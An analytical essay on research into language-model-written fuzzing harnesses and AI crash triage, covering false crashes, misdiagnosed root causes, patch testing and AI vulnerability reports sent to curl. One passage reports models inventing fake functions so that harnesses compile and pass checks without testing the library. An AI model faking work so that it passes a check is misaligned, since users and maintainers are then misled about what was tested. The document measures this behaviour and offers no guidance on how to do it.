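According to Yang and colleagues, many harnesses called internal functions before the library was in the state they require. Others released memory that the library still owned, used the wrong function to release memory, or failed to release it. Others passed invalid values, such as the wrong buffer size. Preferring public functions would presumably have prevented some of these errors.

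Among other checks, HarnessAgent fuzzes each harness for 60 seconds and rejects it if it crashes. Lyu and colleagues point out that such trial runs catch only the mistakes that common inputs trigger. A mistake that needs an unusual input can pass the trial and later look like a library bug. A separate experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this. They had several systems write harnesses for one function from each of 243 projects and then fuzzed the harnesses for an hour. Depending on the system, 5–10% of the harnesses crashed, and manual review found that the harnesses, not the functions under test, caused these crashes.

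When a model could not find the function it needed, it also sometimes wrote a fake one, and the harness then compiled and ran without testing the library. When the models had little information about the project, 10 of the 56 GPT-5 mini harnesses that had passed all the other checks contained a fake function, as did 24 of 61 from DeepSeek V3.2. With the library's declarations and some examples of use, GPT-5 mini's count fell to 5 of 70, while DeepSeek's barely changed, at 23 of 70. HarnessAgent now rejects any harness that defines a function with the same name as its target, but a fake helper function under another name would still pass this check.

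QuartetFuzz has the stricter checks, but its harnesses still caused many false crashes, few of which reached maintainers. Sheng and colleagues ran it on 23 projects with five harnesses each, and the 115 harnesses produced 81 crashes in test runs. The system traced 44 of these (54%) to errors in the harnesses, which it then corrected, and the researchers reported the other 37 to the projects. Further runs with better starting inputs found five more bugs, bringing the total to the 42 reports discussed in the first section.

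The false-positive rate of these reports, 4.8% as published and 6.5% among those decided, was measured mostly under favourable conditions. Of the 42 reports, 24 went to projects that had agreed to collaborate or that the researchers' sponsor had chosen. Maintainers there decided every report, accepting 22 and rejecting 2 (8.3%). The other 18 reports were sent without prior arrangement, and maintainers had accepted 7 and not yet decided on 11. Sheng and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to slow replies. That may well be right, but with only seven of these reports decided, there is little evidence on how QuartetFuzz's reports fare with maintainers who did not expect them.

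Sheng and colleagues also compare their 4.8% with a rate of 94% for NEXZZER, an earlier tool. But the 94% is the share of crashes that NEXZZER filtered out as misuse of the library, while the 4.8% is the share of false reports that remained after QuartetFuzz's filtering. The comparable figure for QuartetFuzz is 54%.

It is also unclear how much of the low rate is due to the four conditions. Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 100 harness-writing tasks, both in full and with parts switched off. The full system produced 96 working harnesses, compared with 83 when it skipped the research into the library's rules and 84 when it skipped the hostile inputs. The experiment measured whether the harnesses worked and how much code they reached, but it did not count false crashes. They also do not report a separate review of the 44 crashes that the model attributed to harness errors. If real library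 bugs caused some of those crashes, the system changed harnesses that were already correct and missed the bugs.

*MASFuzzer* (2026) reports on a third system, which found 43 distinct crashes in C libraries. The harness caused 27 of them (63%) by misusing the library. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because the systems tested different libraries and grouped crashes differently, but in each case the harness caused more than half of the crashes.

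### Why a Java study found no false crashes

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), by contrast, judged all 14 crashes in their study to be genuine library bugs. Their system, described in *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, wrote harnesses for seven functions in six widely used Java libraries. The harnesses caused the crashes in 12-hour runs.

One reason is that Java and C handle errors differently. Java checks each array access while the program runs. If the position does not exist, the program raises an exception, a signal that the calling code can catch, and memory stays intact. A well-written Java library also raises an exception when it receives a bad argument, and its documentation often lists that exception. Loose and colleagues had their model read the documentation and write harnesses that catch the listed exceptions and continue, so that only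 an unexpected exception counts as a crash. In C, a bad argument may corrupt memory, and a sanitizer's trace looks much the same whether the mistake is in the caller or the library.

Java also releases memory automatically, so a Java harness cannot release an object too early or twice. Those errors caused some of the false crashes that Yang and colleagues saw.

But the language cannot be the whole explanation, because a mistake like the one with libaom could also happen in Java. A harness could pass an encoder an array that is too short for the declared format. The encoder would throw an exception, and if the documentation did not mention that exception, the harness would report a false crash.

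The choice of functions probably matters as much. Five of the seven take a single piece of text, such as a web page or JSON data, and must handle whatever it contains, so a harness for them has few rules to break. HarnessAgent instead targeted internal functions with strict requirements.

Twelve of the 14 crashes came from one of the two remaining functions, which belongs to commons-cli, a library that interprets the options a user types after a command. The function needs a list of permitted options as well as the user's text, and the harness made up both. The crashes occurred only with unusual combinations of option settings and malformed text. In a real program the developer writes the list, so a maintainer could argue that some of those settings are the developer's mistake. The researchers themselves judged all 14 crashes to be genuine.

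The sample is also very small, since the 14 crashes come down to three distinct bugs. If 63% of distinct crashes were false, as for MASFuzzer, the chance of all three being genuine would be 0.37³, or about 5%, so the rate for these Java libraries is probably below 63%. But if 30% were false, all three would still be genuine about a third of the time. QuartetFuzz's results also suggest a lower rate. Maintainers of one Java and one JavaScript project accepted all five reports it sent them, although these reports had already been through its filter.

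A harness that catches too many exceptions will report no false crashes, but it will also hide real bugs.

### Errors in harnesses that are already in use

People make these mistakes too. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to examine 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses from 70 C and C++ projects. Experienced developers had written the harnesses, others had reviewed them, and many had run for years.

The audit covered only the harness's logic and its use of the library. A project's own developers may have good reasons to call internal functions, so Sheng and colleagues did not count that as a mistake. When the agent suspected an error, it wrote a corrected harness and fuzzed both versions for 60 seconds. It kept the correction only if the new version reached at least as much code as the old one. After five failed attempts, it dropped the suspicion as mistaken. The audit cost about $720.

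The agent found violations in 53 harnesses, or 9% of the total. Maintainers had confirmed 45 of them and merged corrections for 35 by the time of the paper, and the rest were awaiting review. One more report, about elfutils, a set of tools for examining Linux programs, was wrong. The agent had added a check for empty values, and a maintainer pointed out that the functions already handle them. The true number of faulty harnesses could well be higher than 53, since the agent may have overlooked some and abandoned others it could not repair.

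In 14 cases the old harness had caused false crashes that disappeared with the correction. That is 2.4% of the 586 harnesses, so the "near-zero" false-positive rate that Kilian and Ingram credit to OSS-Fuzz needs a small qualification. The 2.4% is also far below the rates for model-written harnesses, but this comparison slightly favors the old harnesses because developers have had years to notice and remove their false crashes, while the new ones had run for hours at most.

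Other mistakes had hidden real bugs. A harness for the encryption library OpenSSL called functions in the wrong order. After the agent corrected the order, the fuzzer found a read past the end of a buffer in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method. The bug had been there for more than 25 years. A harness for tidy-html5, which cleans up web pages, left out a required call, and adding it revealed a memory leak.

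Many maintainers already know about false crashes from experience. Sheng and colleagues asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects whether they would collaborate on AI-generated harnesses and bug reports. Of the 21 projects that replied, 12 were receptive and 5 refused; the other 29 never answered. The main worry was trust, because maintainers had received reports from earlier automated tools in which the sanitizer trace looked legitimate but the mistake was in the harness. A project that has already spent time on such reports has good reason to be wary of the next one, even if it comes with a reproducer.

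### What checks before fuzzing cannot decide

Whether a crash is the caller's fault can depend on what a project's developers expect of callers. *MASFuzzer* gives the example of a null pointer, which points to nothing and crashes the program if a caller passes it to a C function that does not handle it. The developers of libtiff think checks against this are worth adding, while those of libass, which displays subtitles, think callers are responsible for passing valid values. The same crash is therefore a defect in libtiff and a harness error in libass. Analyzing the code cannot settle such a case unless the policy is written down, and the paper recommends reading the documentation and talking to the developers.

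Nobody knows the full set L(f) of permitted call sequences, so QuartetFuzz reconstructs it from declarations, comments and existing code. If the agent misses a rule, as PromeFuzz's model did for libaom, the harness breaks that rule and produces a false report. If the agent assumes a rule that doesn't exist, the harness follows it and can't find bugs that appear only in programs that don't. The mistaken report about elfutils shows that such assumptions do occur. That one did no harm, but a harness that passes only well-formed values to a parser could miss the bugs an attacker would look for.

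Sheng and colleagues also describe the public-interface condition as a preference, not a strict requirement. If QuartetFuzz finds no public function that leads to the code being tested, it uses an internal one that bypasses as few of the library's checks as possible. A crash from such a harness may be impossible to cause from outside the library, so someone still has to check whether it can happen that way.

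The same model writes the harness, chooses the checks used to test it and interprets the crashes. If the harness is based on a wrong assumption about the library, the model will probably not produce the input that would expose it. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks only approximate the formal conditions and that this makes their claims less certain.

A harness that expects the wrong result, as in the libyaml case, is even harder to screen for, because it may use the library correctly. After people had worked out the mistake, the researchers gave ChatGPT the code, an explanation of the mistake and an input that caused a crash, and asked it to repair the harness. They concluded that a repair may take several rounds with different crashing inputs.

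A more convincing test of a crash is to reproduce it without the harness. Lyu and colleagues triggered seven of the 21 bugs that FuzzAgent had found in libaom through two command-line programs that come with the library, using only specially crafted files or arguments. Errors in FuzzAgent's harnesses cannot explain those seven. The other 14 may be just as real, since the two programs do not use all of libaom's features, but the evidence for them still depends on whether the harness used the library correctly.

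## Wrong explanations of real crashes

A bug report can give the wrong explanation for a real crash recorded by a sanitizer. The report may attribute an error in the harness to the library, or identify the right library but the wrong mistake in it. How to prevent these errors depends on why the model made them.

### Inventing, lacking and misreading facts

In the tinypic example from the first section, the library read one pixel past the end of a block because `tp_load` had recorded a height of 16 for a picture of 15 rows. Suppose a model's bug report lists `tp_crop` as the cause instead.

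An AI-generated explanation of a real crash may include an invented fact. For example, it may cite the manual for the claim that `tp_crop` accepts any crop area, when the manual contains no such sentence.

The model may have misdiagnosed the crash because neither the source code nor the trace shows what the recorded height was during the run. The code does show that `tp_crop` compares the crop area with that height. The model's explanation, that this comparison is off by one, is based on the assumption that the height was correct.

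The model may also have misread a fact. For example, a debugger shows a recorded height of 16 for a file with only 15 rows, and the model assumes the sixteenth row is deliberate padding.

Only the invention is clearly a hallucination, although people often use that word for all of these errors. A model that lacked the height made a reasonable guess from the information it had. When a model misread the debugger's output, it drew a wrong conclusion from true facts, which we would call a mistake if a person did it.

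A model that lacks information can easily end up inventing it, though. For example, it may write "the height is 15 at this point" without having seen the recorded height. That is an invention even if the number happens to be right. Writing "the height is presumably 15" instead marks the number as a guess, so the maintainer knows what to check.

Each kind of error also has a different remedy. Comparing every quotation and line number with the source exposes most inventions, and a program can do much of that. Missing facts require a debugger or better documentation, and a more capable model helps little without them. Misreadings require a stronger model or a human reader. People who attribute every wrong explanation to hallucination will tend to wait for a better model even when the current one needs a debugger.

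### What the model gets to see

PromeFuzz, the system that misjudged the libaom crash, filters crashes by asking a language model about each one. *PROMEFUZZ* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows the prompt and answer for a libtiff crash that the model explained correctly. The prompt contains the harness, the sanitizer's report, the library code around the crash and related data definitions. The model has to identify the kind of crash, the part of the library causing it and the root cause, and decide whether the library has a bug or the harness misused it.

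The harness had allocated a block of memory based on the picture's width and height, then called a function that reads the picture in rectangular tiles and uses the tile's size to work out where to write. A tile can be larger than the picture, and in this case the function wrote past the end of the block. The model's answer was that the harness had misused libtiff, because the caller must make the block large enough for a tile.

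The mistake resembles the one in libaom, but here the prompt included both the allocation in the harness and the library code that copies by tile size, so the model only had to compare them to find the cause. The libaom prompt lacked both the rule about plane sizes and the format chosen during the run.

The prompt is also slightly leading, because the question of which part of the library is causing the crash comes before the question of whether the library is at fault. This order may lead to some verdicts that wrongly blame the library. Repeating the test on the same crashes with a neutral question would show whether it does.

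### How often the explanations were wrong

Lyu and colleagues compared FuzzAgent with three systems that use language models to write harnesses: PromeFuzz, PromptFuzz and ProteusFuzz. PromptFuzz runs each harness briefly and discards those that fail, but it doesn't use a model to judge later crashes. ProteusFuzz extends PromeFuzz with an agent that revises harnesses when fuzzing stops reaching new code.

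The test covered 20 C and C++ libraries, from cJSON with 13,000 lines of code to OpenCV with more than three million. Seventeen had appeared in earlier evaluations of the competing systems. Every system used the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. Each had up to 24 hours to produce harnesses for a library, in five independent rounds. The researchers fuzzed the harnesses from each round in five 24-hour runs, then judged by hand every distinct crash that a system had kept as a library bug.

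| System | Candidates kept | Real library bugs | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

PromptFuzz could run on only 16 of the libraries. PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz could run on 17, because the preparation they share did not finish within 24 hours for protobuf, OpenSSL and OpenCV. The missing libraries do not explain the low bug counts, since FuzzAgent found 81 of its 102 bugs in the other 17.

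PromeFuzz began with 6,279 crash reports. Its model labelled 3,568 of them (57%) as potential bugs, and removing duplicates left the 316 candidates. All 315 false ones were harness errors, and Lyu and colleagues sorted them by what had gone wrong in the analysis:

- In 239 cases (76%), the verdict depended on the program's state during the run, such as whether an object was still valid or which part of the program owned a block of memory. The model could not see that state.
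- In 55 cases (17%), the prompt left out the rule that the harness had broken, or a function needed to understand it.
- In the other 21 cases (7%), the model had enough evidence and misread it.

In 294 of the 315 cases, the model lacked a fact it needed. The classification covers only the evidence the model had, so it has no category for invented details. Some of the 294 explanations may well contain made-up values for state the model could not see.

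A model that lacks a decisive fact can also report that the fact is missing. The project's page, *PromeFuzz*, describes three labels for an analysed crash: "possibly" a real vulnerability, "likely" a false positive, or unclassified and needing further investigation. Many of the 294 crashes belonged under the third label. It was excusable that the model lacked the facts to classify them, but its explanations should have been less confident.

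FuzzAgent's much better result fits this diagnosis, because its agent can inspect the program's memory in a debugger and look up rules as it needs them. But FuzzAgent also writes its harnesses differently. It works out how to create each object, in what order to call the functions and which code has to release the memory, which should prevent many harness errors. Lyu and colleagues tested the system without this step and, separately, without the agent that looks for untested code, but they measured only how much code the fuzzer reached. They did not test the system without its crash analysis. A fairer test of the debugger would give both filters the same crashes.

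The table also doesn't count real bugs that were wrongly rejected. FuzzAgent reduced 1,098 crash reports to 128 candidates and classified the rest as duplicates or harness errors. Lyu and colleagues do not report checking the rejected crashes by hand, so nobody knows how many real bugs were among them.

### The errors that remained, and a newer model

The researchers dropped six of FuzzAgent's 26 false candidates after feedback from maintainers and caught the other 20 themselves by reproducing the crashes. In 12 of those 20, the agent had not found the relevant rule in the library's documentation, and in the other eight it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

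Unseen program state caused none of the 20 errors, though it was the largest cause of PromeFuzz's. Misreading caused 8 of the 20 (40%), compared with 21 of PromeFuzz's errors (7%). This is consistent with better tools mostly removing errors caused by missing facts and leaving errors of reasoning.

Lyu and colleagues then gave the same 20 crashes to a newer model, GLM-5.2, which correctly classified 14 of them as harness errors. They do not say which 14, but 12 of the 20 were cases of missing rules and eight were cases of wrong conclusions, so the newer model must have corrected at least six of the first kind and at least two of the second. It was apparently better both at finding rules and at reasoning from them.

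"Harness error" was the right answer for all 20 crashes, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 20 out of 20. GLM-5.2 would also have to recognise the 102 real bugs to show better judgement, and the paper reports no such test. If it kept all of them, 102 of 114 candidates would be real, or 89% instead of 80%. If it wrongly rejected 20 of them, 82 of 94 would be real, or 87%, which would still look like an improvement even though about a fifth of the real bugs had been lost.

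*FalseCrashReducer* (2025) adds two checks to OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's system for writing harnesses with language models. The first works out constraints on a function's inputs before the harness is written. In the second, after a crash, a model examines the code that calls the crashing function to decide whether the crash could happen when the program starts from one of its normal entry points. In a test on 1,500 functions, the constraints reduced spurious crashes by up to 8%, and the full system cut reported crashes by more than half. The larger reduction counts all reported crashes, real or spurious, so it does not by itself show how much more accurate the reports became.

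### Two very different figures for PromeFuzz

Sheng and colleagues write that a filter based on the model DeepSeek-R1 raised PromeFuzz's precision, the share of reported findings that are real, from 2.7% to 89.7%. Lyu and colleagues measured a precision of 0.32%.

These claims rest on only two measurements, because Sheng and colleagues copied theirs from the PromeFuzz paper. They list 29 crashes for PromeFuzz, of which 10.3% were false, which leaves 26 real ones. The PromeFuzz paper also reports 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 21 of them confirmed by the libraries' maintainers.

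| | PromeFuzz's developers | FuzzAgent's developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct crashes counted | 29 | 316 |
| Judged real | 26 | 1 |
| Precision | 89.7% | 0.32% |
| Model that judged the crashes | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Rounds of harness writing per library | 1 | 5 |

Both teams counted distinct crashes, so the units look much the same, though the teams may have grouped crashes by different rules. The libraries probably overlap a great deal too. The explanation has to account for both the fall in real bugs from 26 to 1 and the rise in false ones from 3 to 315.

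Maintainers have presumably fixed many of the bugs that PromeFuzz found in 2025, so a later test could not find them again. This can explain much of the fall in the number of real bugs found, but little of the gap in precision. Even if all 26 bugs had still been there, they would have made up only 8% of the 341 candidates.

Repeating the experiment also lowers precision. Each round produces new harnesses with new mistakes, while the bugs in the library stay the same, so false crashes accumulate faster than real ones. But even if the 315 false crashes were spread evenly over the five rounds, each would still have 63, compared with 3 in the original evaluation.

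The filter itself may have worked less well in the second test. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. PromeFuzz's project page recommends a reasoning model for analysing crashes and an ordinary one for writing harnesses. Lyu and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 for everything and do not say whether its reasoning mode was on. If it was off, their test put PromeFuzz at a disadvantage.

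The two teams also disagree about code coverage. According to Lyu and colleagues, the PromeFuzz paper reports that its harnesses covered 1.22 times as many code branches as PromptFuzz's on the same libraries, but in Lyu and colleagues' own test the ratio was 0.95. They attribute the difference to chance, because PromeFuzz's coverage varied about twice as much between rounds of harness writing as between fuzzing runs with the same harnesses. This variation is a good reason to distrust a single round, but the two teams may also have configured the system differently.

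The people who judged the crashes and measured 0.32% were competitors with some reason to find fault. Three of FuzzAgent's five authors also wrote *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023), which introduced PromptFuzz, and PromeFuzz's developers present their system as an improvement on PromptFuzz. In their slides, Liu, Deng and colleagues show a "confirmed bug" that PromptFuzz had found in libpcap, along with the documentation and the maintainer's response, and conclude that it was a false positive.

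Rivalry is unlikely to be the main explanation, however, because some of PromptFuzz's own authors later reported a much lower precision for it too. According to figures that Sheng and colleagues collected, the original PromptFuzz paper reported 44 crashes, of which 13.6% were false, for a precision of 86%. The FuzzAgent paper, which shares three authors with the original, put the precision at 6%. The cause may have been newer versions of the libraries, more rounds or stricter judging, and it probably affected PromeFuzz too.

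Neither number is a good guide to what a new user of PromeFuzz should expect. The 89.7% comes from one round of harness writing, reported by the system's developers, and the 0.32% may come from a configuration they advise against. Precision in repeated use is probably well below 89.7%, since harness errors keep accumulating. Measuring how good the filter is would require applying both models to the same set of crashes, judged by the libraries' maintainers.

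The conflict also weakens Sheng and colleagues' claim that their 4.8% false-positive rate is the lowest among systems based on language models. A ranking based on figures copied from different papers means very little if the same tool can score 10.3% in one paper and 99.7% in another.

### Real bugs with the wrong cause

These figures concern whether the library or the harness was at fault, not whether a report about a genuine library bug gave the right cause. Lyu and colleagues sent maintainers a root-cause analysis with each of the 102 bugs, and Sheng and colleagues did the same with their 42 reports, but neither team says how many of the analyses were correct. A maintainer who acknowledges a bug agrees that the library is faulty, but may have found a different cause.

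QuartetFuzz found a bug in ICU where the crash and the mistake were in different functions. The program crashed in a destructor, the code that cleans up an object when a caller deletes it. This destructor releases memory through several pointers in the object. The mistake was in the constructor, the code that sets up the object. When the constructor hits an error, it returns early and leaves those pointers unset, so the destructor later tries to release memory at whatever addresses they happen to contain.

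A trace of this crash points to the destructor. A model given only the trace and the nearby code might generate a fix that checks for null pointers there before releasing anything. The check would be unreliable, because an unset pointer may hold any value left over from earlier use of the memory. Setting the pointers at the start of the constructor, before anything can fail, would address the cause.

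A wrong root cause can also make the bug count wrong. Systems usually group crashes by their stack traces, so one coding error that causes failures in several functions may be counted as several bugs. In the FuzzAgent paper's list, two integer overflows in different libaom files share an issue number. They may be separate errors reported together or one error with two symptoms, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing the root cause.

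### Why a patch that stops the crash proves little

Many AI-generated reports include a patch, and an obvious test is to apply it and run the reproducer again. If the crash has gone, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation was right. But at least four different patches would stop the tinypic crash:

1. `copy_row` checks the true size of the block and refuses to read past its end.
2. `tp_load` allocates one extra row. The read now stays inside the block, but it returns leftover memory as if it were part of the picture. AddressSanitizer does not report this, because the program owns the memory.
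3. `tp_load` rejects every picture in the affected format. Nothing crashes, and users can no longer open valid files.
4. `tp_load` records the correct height.

All four patches pass the test, but only the last one corrects the mistake. A crash results from a chain of events, and breaking the chain at any point prevents the crash.

Bayes' rule shows how little the test adds. The odds that an explanation is right, after a test, are the odds before it multiplied by

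P(test passes | explanation right) / P(test passes | explanation wrong).

Suppose an explanation of a crash has a 50% chance of being right. A patch based on a right explanation stops the crash 95% of the time, and one based on a wrong explanation stops it 80% of the time. A successful patch then multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to only 54%. These numbers are invented, but a successful patch is weak evidence for an explanation whenever wrong explanations lead to working patches almost as often as right ones do.

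A patch that fails is more informative. In the same example, the patch fails 5% of the time when the explanation is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, so a failure lowers the probability that the explanation is right from 50% to 20%.

Regression tests have the same limitation. After QuartetFuzz found three bugs in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, the maintainers added the crashing inputs to the project's tests. Those tests will show whether the same failures return, but not whether the fixes corrected the cause or whether similar inputs are safe.

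The argument also holds for corrections to a harness. Suppose a picture library mishandles pictures of odd width, and a model wrongly infers that callers must supply even widths. It changes the harness to produce only even widths, and the crash disappears, just as it would if the harness had been at fault. When PromeFuzz's model attributes a crash to a harness misusing a function, the system records the rule that the harness supposedly broke and uses it to write later harnesses. This is sensible if the rule exists, but if the model made it up to explain a real bug, all later harnesses will avoid the inputs that trigger the bug and will no longer reveal it.

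### Evidence that would identify the cause

The most direct evidence is the first wrong value. In a debugger, someone can stop tinypic right after `tp_load` and compare the recorded height with the number of rows in the file. If the height is already 16 instead of 15, the mistake happened before `tp_crop` or `copy_row` ran, so neither can have caused it. The debugger method that FuzzAgent uses to tell harness errors from library bugs can also show which of two functions within a library is at fault.

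A wrong value might still be irrelevant to the crash, so the developer next changes only that value. They stop the program after `tp_load`, set the height to 15 and let the program continue. If the crash disappears, the wrong height was necessary for it. The reverse experiment is to load a valid picture, raise its height by one and see whether the same crash appears. Together, these experiments are much stronger evidence than a successful patch, because they leave the rest of the program unchanged.

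A correct explanation should also predict failures that nobody has observed. If the height is wrong, a function that rotates the picture or saves it to a file should fail on the same input too. If the bug were in `tp_crop`, those functions would work. After a patch to `tp_load`, all of them should work, while a check in `copy_row` may protect only some of them.

Suppose a patch based on a right explanation passes such a test on another function 95% of the time, and one based on a wrong explanation only 10% of the time. If the patch in the earlier example passes, the probability that its explanation is right rises from 54% to 92%. This second test is far more informative than another run of the reproducer, because a patch based on a wrong explanation would probably fail it.

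The patched program must also load valid pictures as before, with the right pixels. Checking this would expose the patches that reject the format or add a row of leftover memory. It also helps to fuzz the patched version again and compare how much code the inputs reach, as Sheng and colleagues did with corrected harnesses. A drop would suggest that the patch stopped the crash by keeping the program from reaching that code. A correct fix may also reject some inputs earlier, so a drop in a library's coverage calls for a closer look but does not prove that the patch is wrong.

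The location of the maintainers' fix is also useful evidence of the cause, since they know the code best. It isn't conclusive, because they may add a check near the crash as a stopgap and leave the underlying mistake for later. Measuring how often models name the right cause would therefore require recording the maintainers' explanation as well as the lines they changed.

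## Real bugs wrongly reported as vulnerabilities

A report can correctly identify a bug in a library and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability. This is probably now the most common error in reports to curl. A better debugger does little to prevent it, because the missing facts are about how people use the software.

### What turns a bug into a vulnerability

The maintainers of tinypic can tell from its code alone whether it records a picture's height correctly. But whether an attacker can exploit a wrong height depends on the programs that use tinypic, and the maintainers have never seen most of them. They have to judge each bug based on assumptions about those programs.

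One assumption is about who supplies the input. A photo-sharing site opens images from strangers, while a game may open only its own artwork. Maintainers of an image library normally treat every image as possibly hostile, but they are more trusting of settings that only the application's developer can choose.

The documentation also matters, because a caller who does something the manual forbids has no guarantee of safety. A documented limitation is similar. If the manual warns that tinypic accepts pictures of any size, an application that opens strangers' pictures has to set its own limit.

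The hardest thing to determine is what an application would plausibly do. Suppose tinypic reads past the end of a block when a program crops a picture to a width of zero, rotates it and then crops it again. The manual permits every step, a sanitizer confirms the bad read, and the maintainers fix it. The report is right that this is a bug, but wrong to call it a vulnerability, because hardly any program would keep editing a picture after cropping it to nothing, so an attacker would have nothing to attack.

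Some projects publish the assumptions they use to decide which bugs are vulnerabilities. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a failure that occurs only when an application uses the library in an undocumented way is probably not a security problem. Attacks that require existing access to the user's system or local network must meet a higher standard, because an intruder with enough rights to attack curl could probably do worse things directly. Small memory leaks, transfers that never end and flaws in curl's test programs don't count as vulnerabilities.

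If a malicious server can crash curl but do nothing worse, curl's maintainers usually don't consider that a vulnerability. Such a server could already stall the transfer or send enormous amounts of data, and applications should be able to survive a crash. The maintainers of a web server might well judge the same crash differently, because one attacker could cut off the site's other users. The CVE Program's rules count making a service less available as a security impact. So a model that has learned from other projects what counts as a vulnerability will probably misjudge some crashes in curl.

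Applying the policy still requires judgment. The curl team describes its list of exclusions as incomplete and accepts that people may disagree about what the documentation means. In those cases, the team might still agree with the reporter.

### A faulty certificate check that got no CVE number

Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes a real but harmless bug that came close to being a vulnerability. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and a wildcard certificate covers all names with a given ending, such as `.example.com`. curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for the name `.example.com` itself, with nothing before the dot. In principle, it could therefore have trusted an impostor.

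The internet's name system does not allow names that start with a dot, so the address would have to come from somewhere else, such as a file on the user's computer. The impostor would also need a wildcard certificate for that ending, and the user would need a copy of curl built with one of the affected encryption libraries. The curl team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025, added tests for it, and then debated whether it deserved a CVE number. They decided the severity was "lower than LOW" and assigned none.

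The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. It was the first such dispute since curl gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, got much the same answer each time, and agreed on 24 June that the bug was not a vulnerability.

curl had two reasons, and they are not equally strong. Its formal answer was that the attack required a privileged attacker on the local system. Such an attacker hardly needs the bug, however many people use curl. Stenberg also argues that the whole series of conditions is too unlikely to matter in practice, which is a guess about roughly thirty billion installations.

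Stenberg argues against assigning a CVE number whenever there is doubt, because every curl CVE makes security teams all over the world check their products and install updates. The curl project doesn't have to do that work, so it could easily ignore it. His argument is convincing for a bug that no attacker could use, but a project could also use it as a respectable reason to reject reports that are merely inconvenient. The right to appeal is a partial safeguard, although this appeal took more than four months.

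### Forty-five claimed vulnerabilities in curl

The clearest figures on how often AI systems misjudge whether a bug is a vulnerability come from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for important open-source projects. According to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026), people at the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates when the service launched in October 2026. Projects that join therefore receive the models' reports without human review, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*.

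A curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October. On 5 November, curl received an automated email that announced 45 security vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
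| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real bugs and 5 (11%) were real vulnerabilities. The false-positive share is therefore 89% if the findings are read as vulnerability reports, or 9% if they are read as bug reports. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's statistics for findings reviewed by outside firms are closer to the second reading. Its "true positive rate" is the share that these firms confirm as real, including duplicates and findings that a maintainer will not fix. This rate can therefore be high even when the confirmation rate at curl is low.

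The findings came with reproducers, which evidently did not prevent the mistakes. A reproducer shows what a program does, but someone still has to know what the program should do and who could exploit its behavior.

The completely wrong finding described curl's proper method as the flaw and recommended an inferior one, which would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg gives no details, but an invented case in tinypic shows how this can happen. Rows are numbered from 0, so a picture of 15 rows ends with row 14, and tinypic correctly accepts a row only if its number is less than the height. A model that wrongly counts rows from 1 might report that tinypic loses the last row and suggest accepting row 15 as well. That patch would let the program read past the end of the picture. If a project merged AI-written security patches without review, one such patch could do more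 harm than a dozen false reports.

Even the correct findings took maintainers a lot of time. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into, and says it seems reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this trivial.

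### How much of the 11% is due to curl's own rules

curl had been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. It now classifies more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs than it used to, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg does not say how many.

The reports curl usually receives offer a rough comparison. In April, Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, and he gives about 43% as the average share of ordinary bugs earlier in the year. If both figures describe roughly the same reports, about 41% were neither, which may include duplicates as well as mistakes.

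By these figures, OSS Scanner was much better than the usual reporter at finding real problems (91% against about 59%). Its lower share of vulnerabilities is only weak evidence of worse judgement. Two more confirmations would have raised that share to 7 of 45 (15.6%). Even if each finding had a 15.5% chance of being a vulnerability, a batch of 45 would contain five or fewer about 28% of the time.

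A fairer test of judgement looks only at the real problems. About 26% of those in ordinary reports were vulnerabilities (15.5 out of 58.5), compared with 12% of those from OSS Scanner (5 out of 41). To match the ordinary reports, the scanner would have needed 11 vulnerabilities, six more than it had, and the stricter rules could perhaps account for that difference. The scanner also came late. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, so many of the more serious flaws had probably already been found.

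The scanner classified 45 of its 68 findings (66%) as vulnerabilities and the other 23 as ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet analysed in mid-November. The Claude Mythos Preview scan of curl in May classified a much smaller share of its findings as vulnerabilities. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and about twenty non-security bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among the twenty.

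Curl's security team took several hours to sort the five "confirmed" findings from a scan of 178,000 lines of code. Three were documented shortcomings, which the team rejected, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The findings were "confirmed" only in the sense that the model, according to the scan's report, had checked each one again by reading the source code before recording it.

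The two scans are hard to compare as tests of a model, because five claims is a very small sample and Anthropic does not seem to say exactly which model OSS Scanner uses. But they do show that a confirmation rate depends on how many findings are labeled as vulnerabilities. If the May scan had labeled all its findings that way, as many careless reporters would, its rate would have fallen from 20% to about 4% with the same findings.

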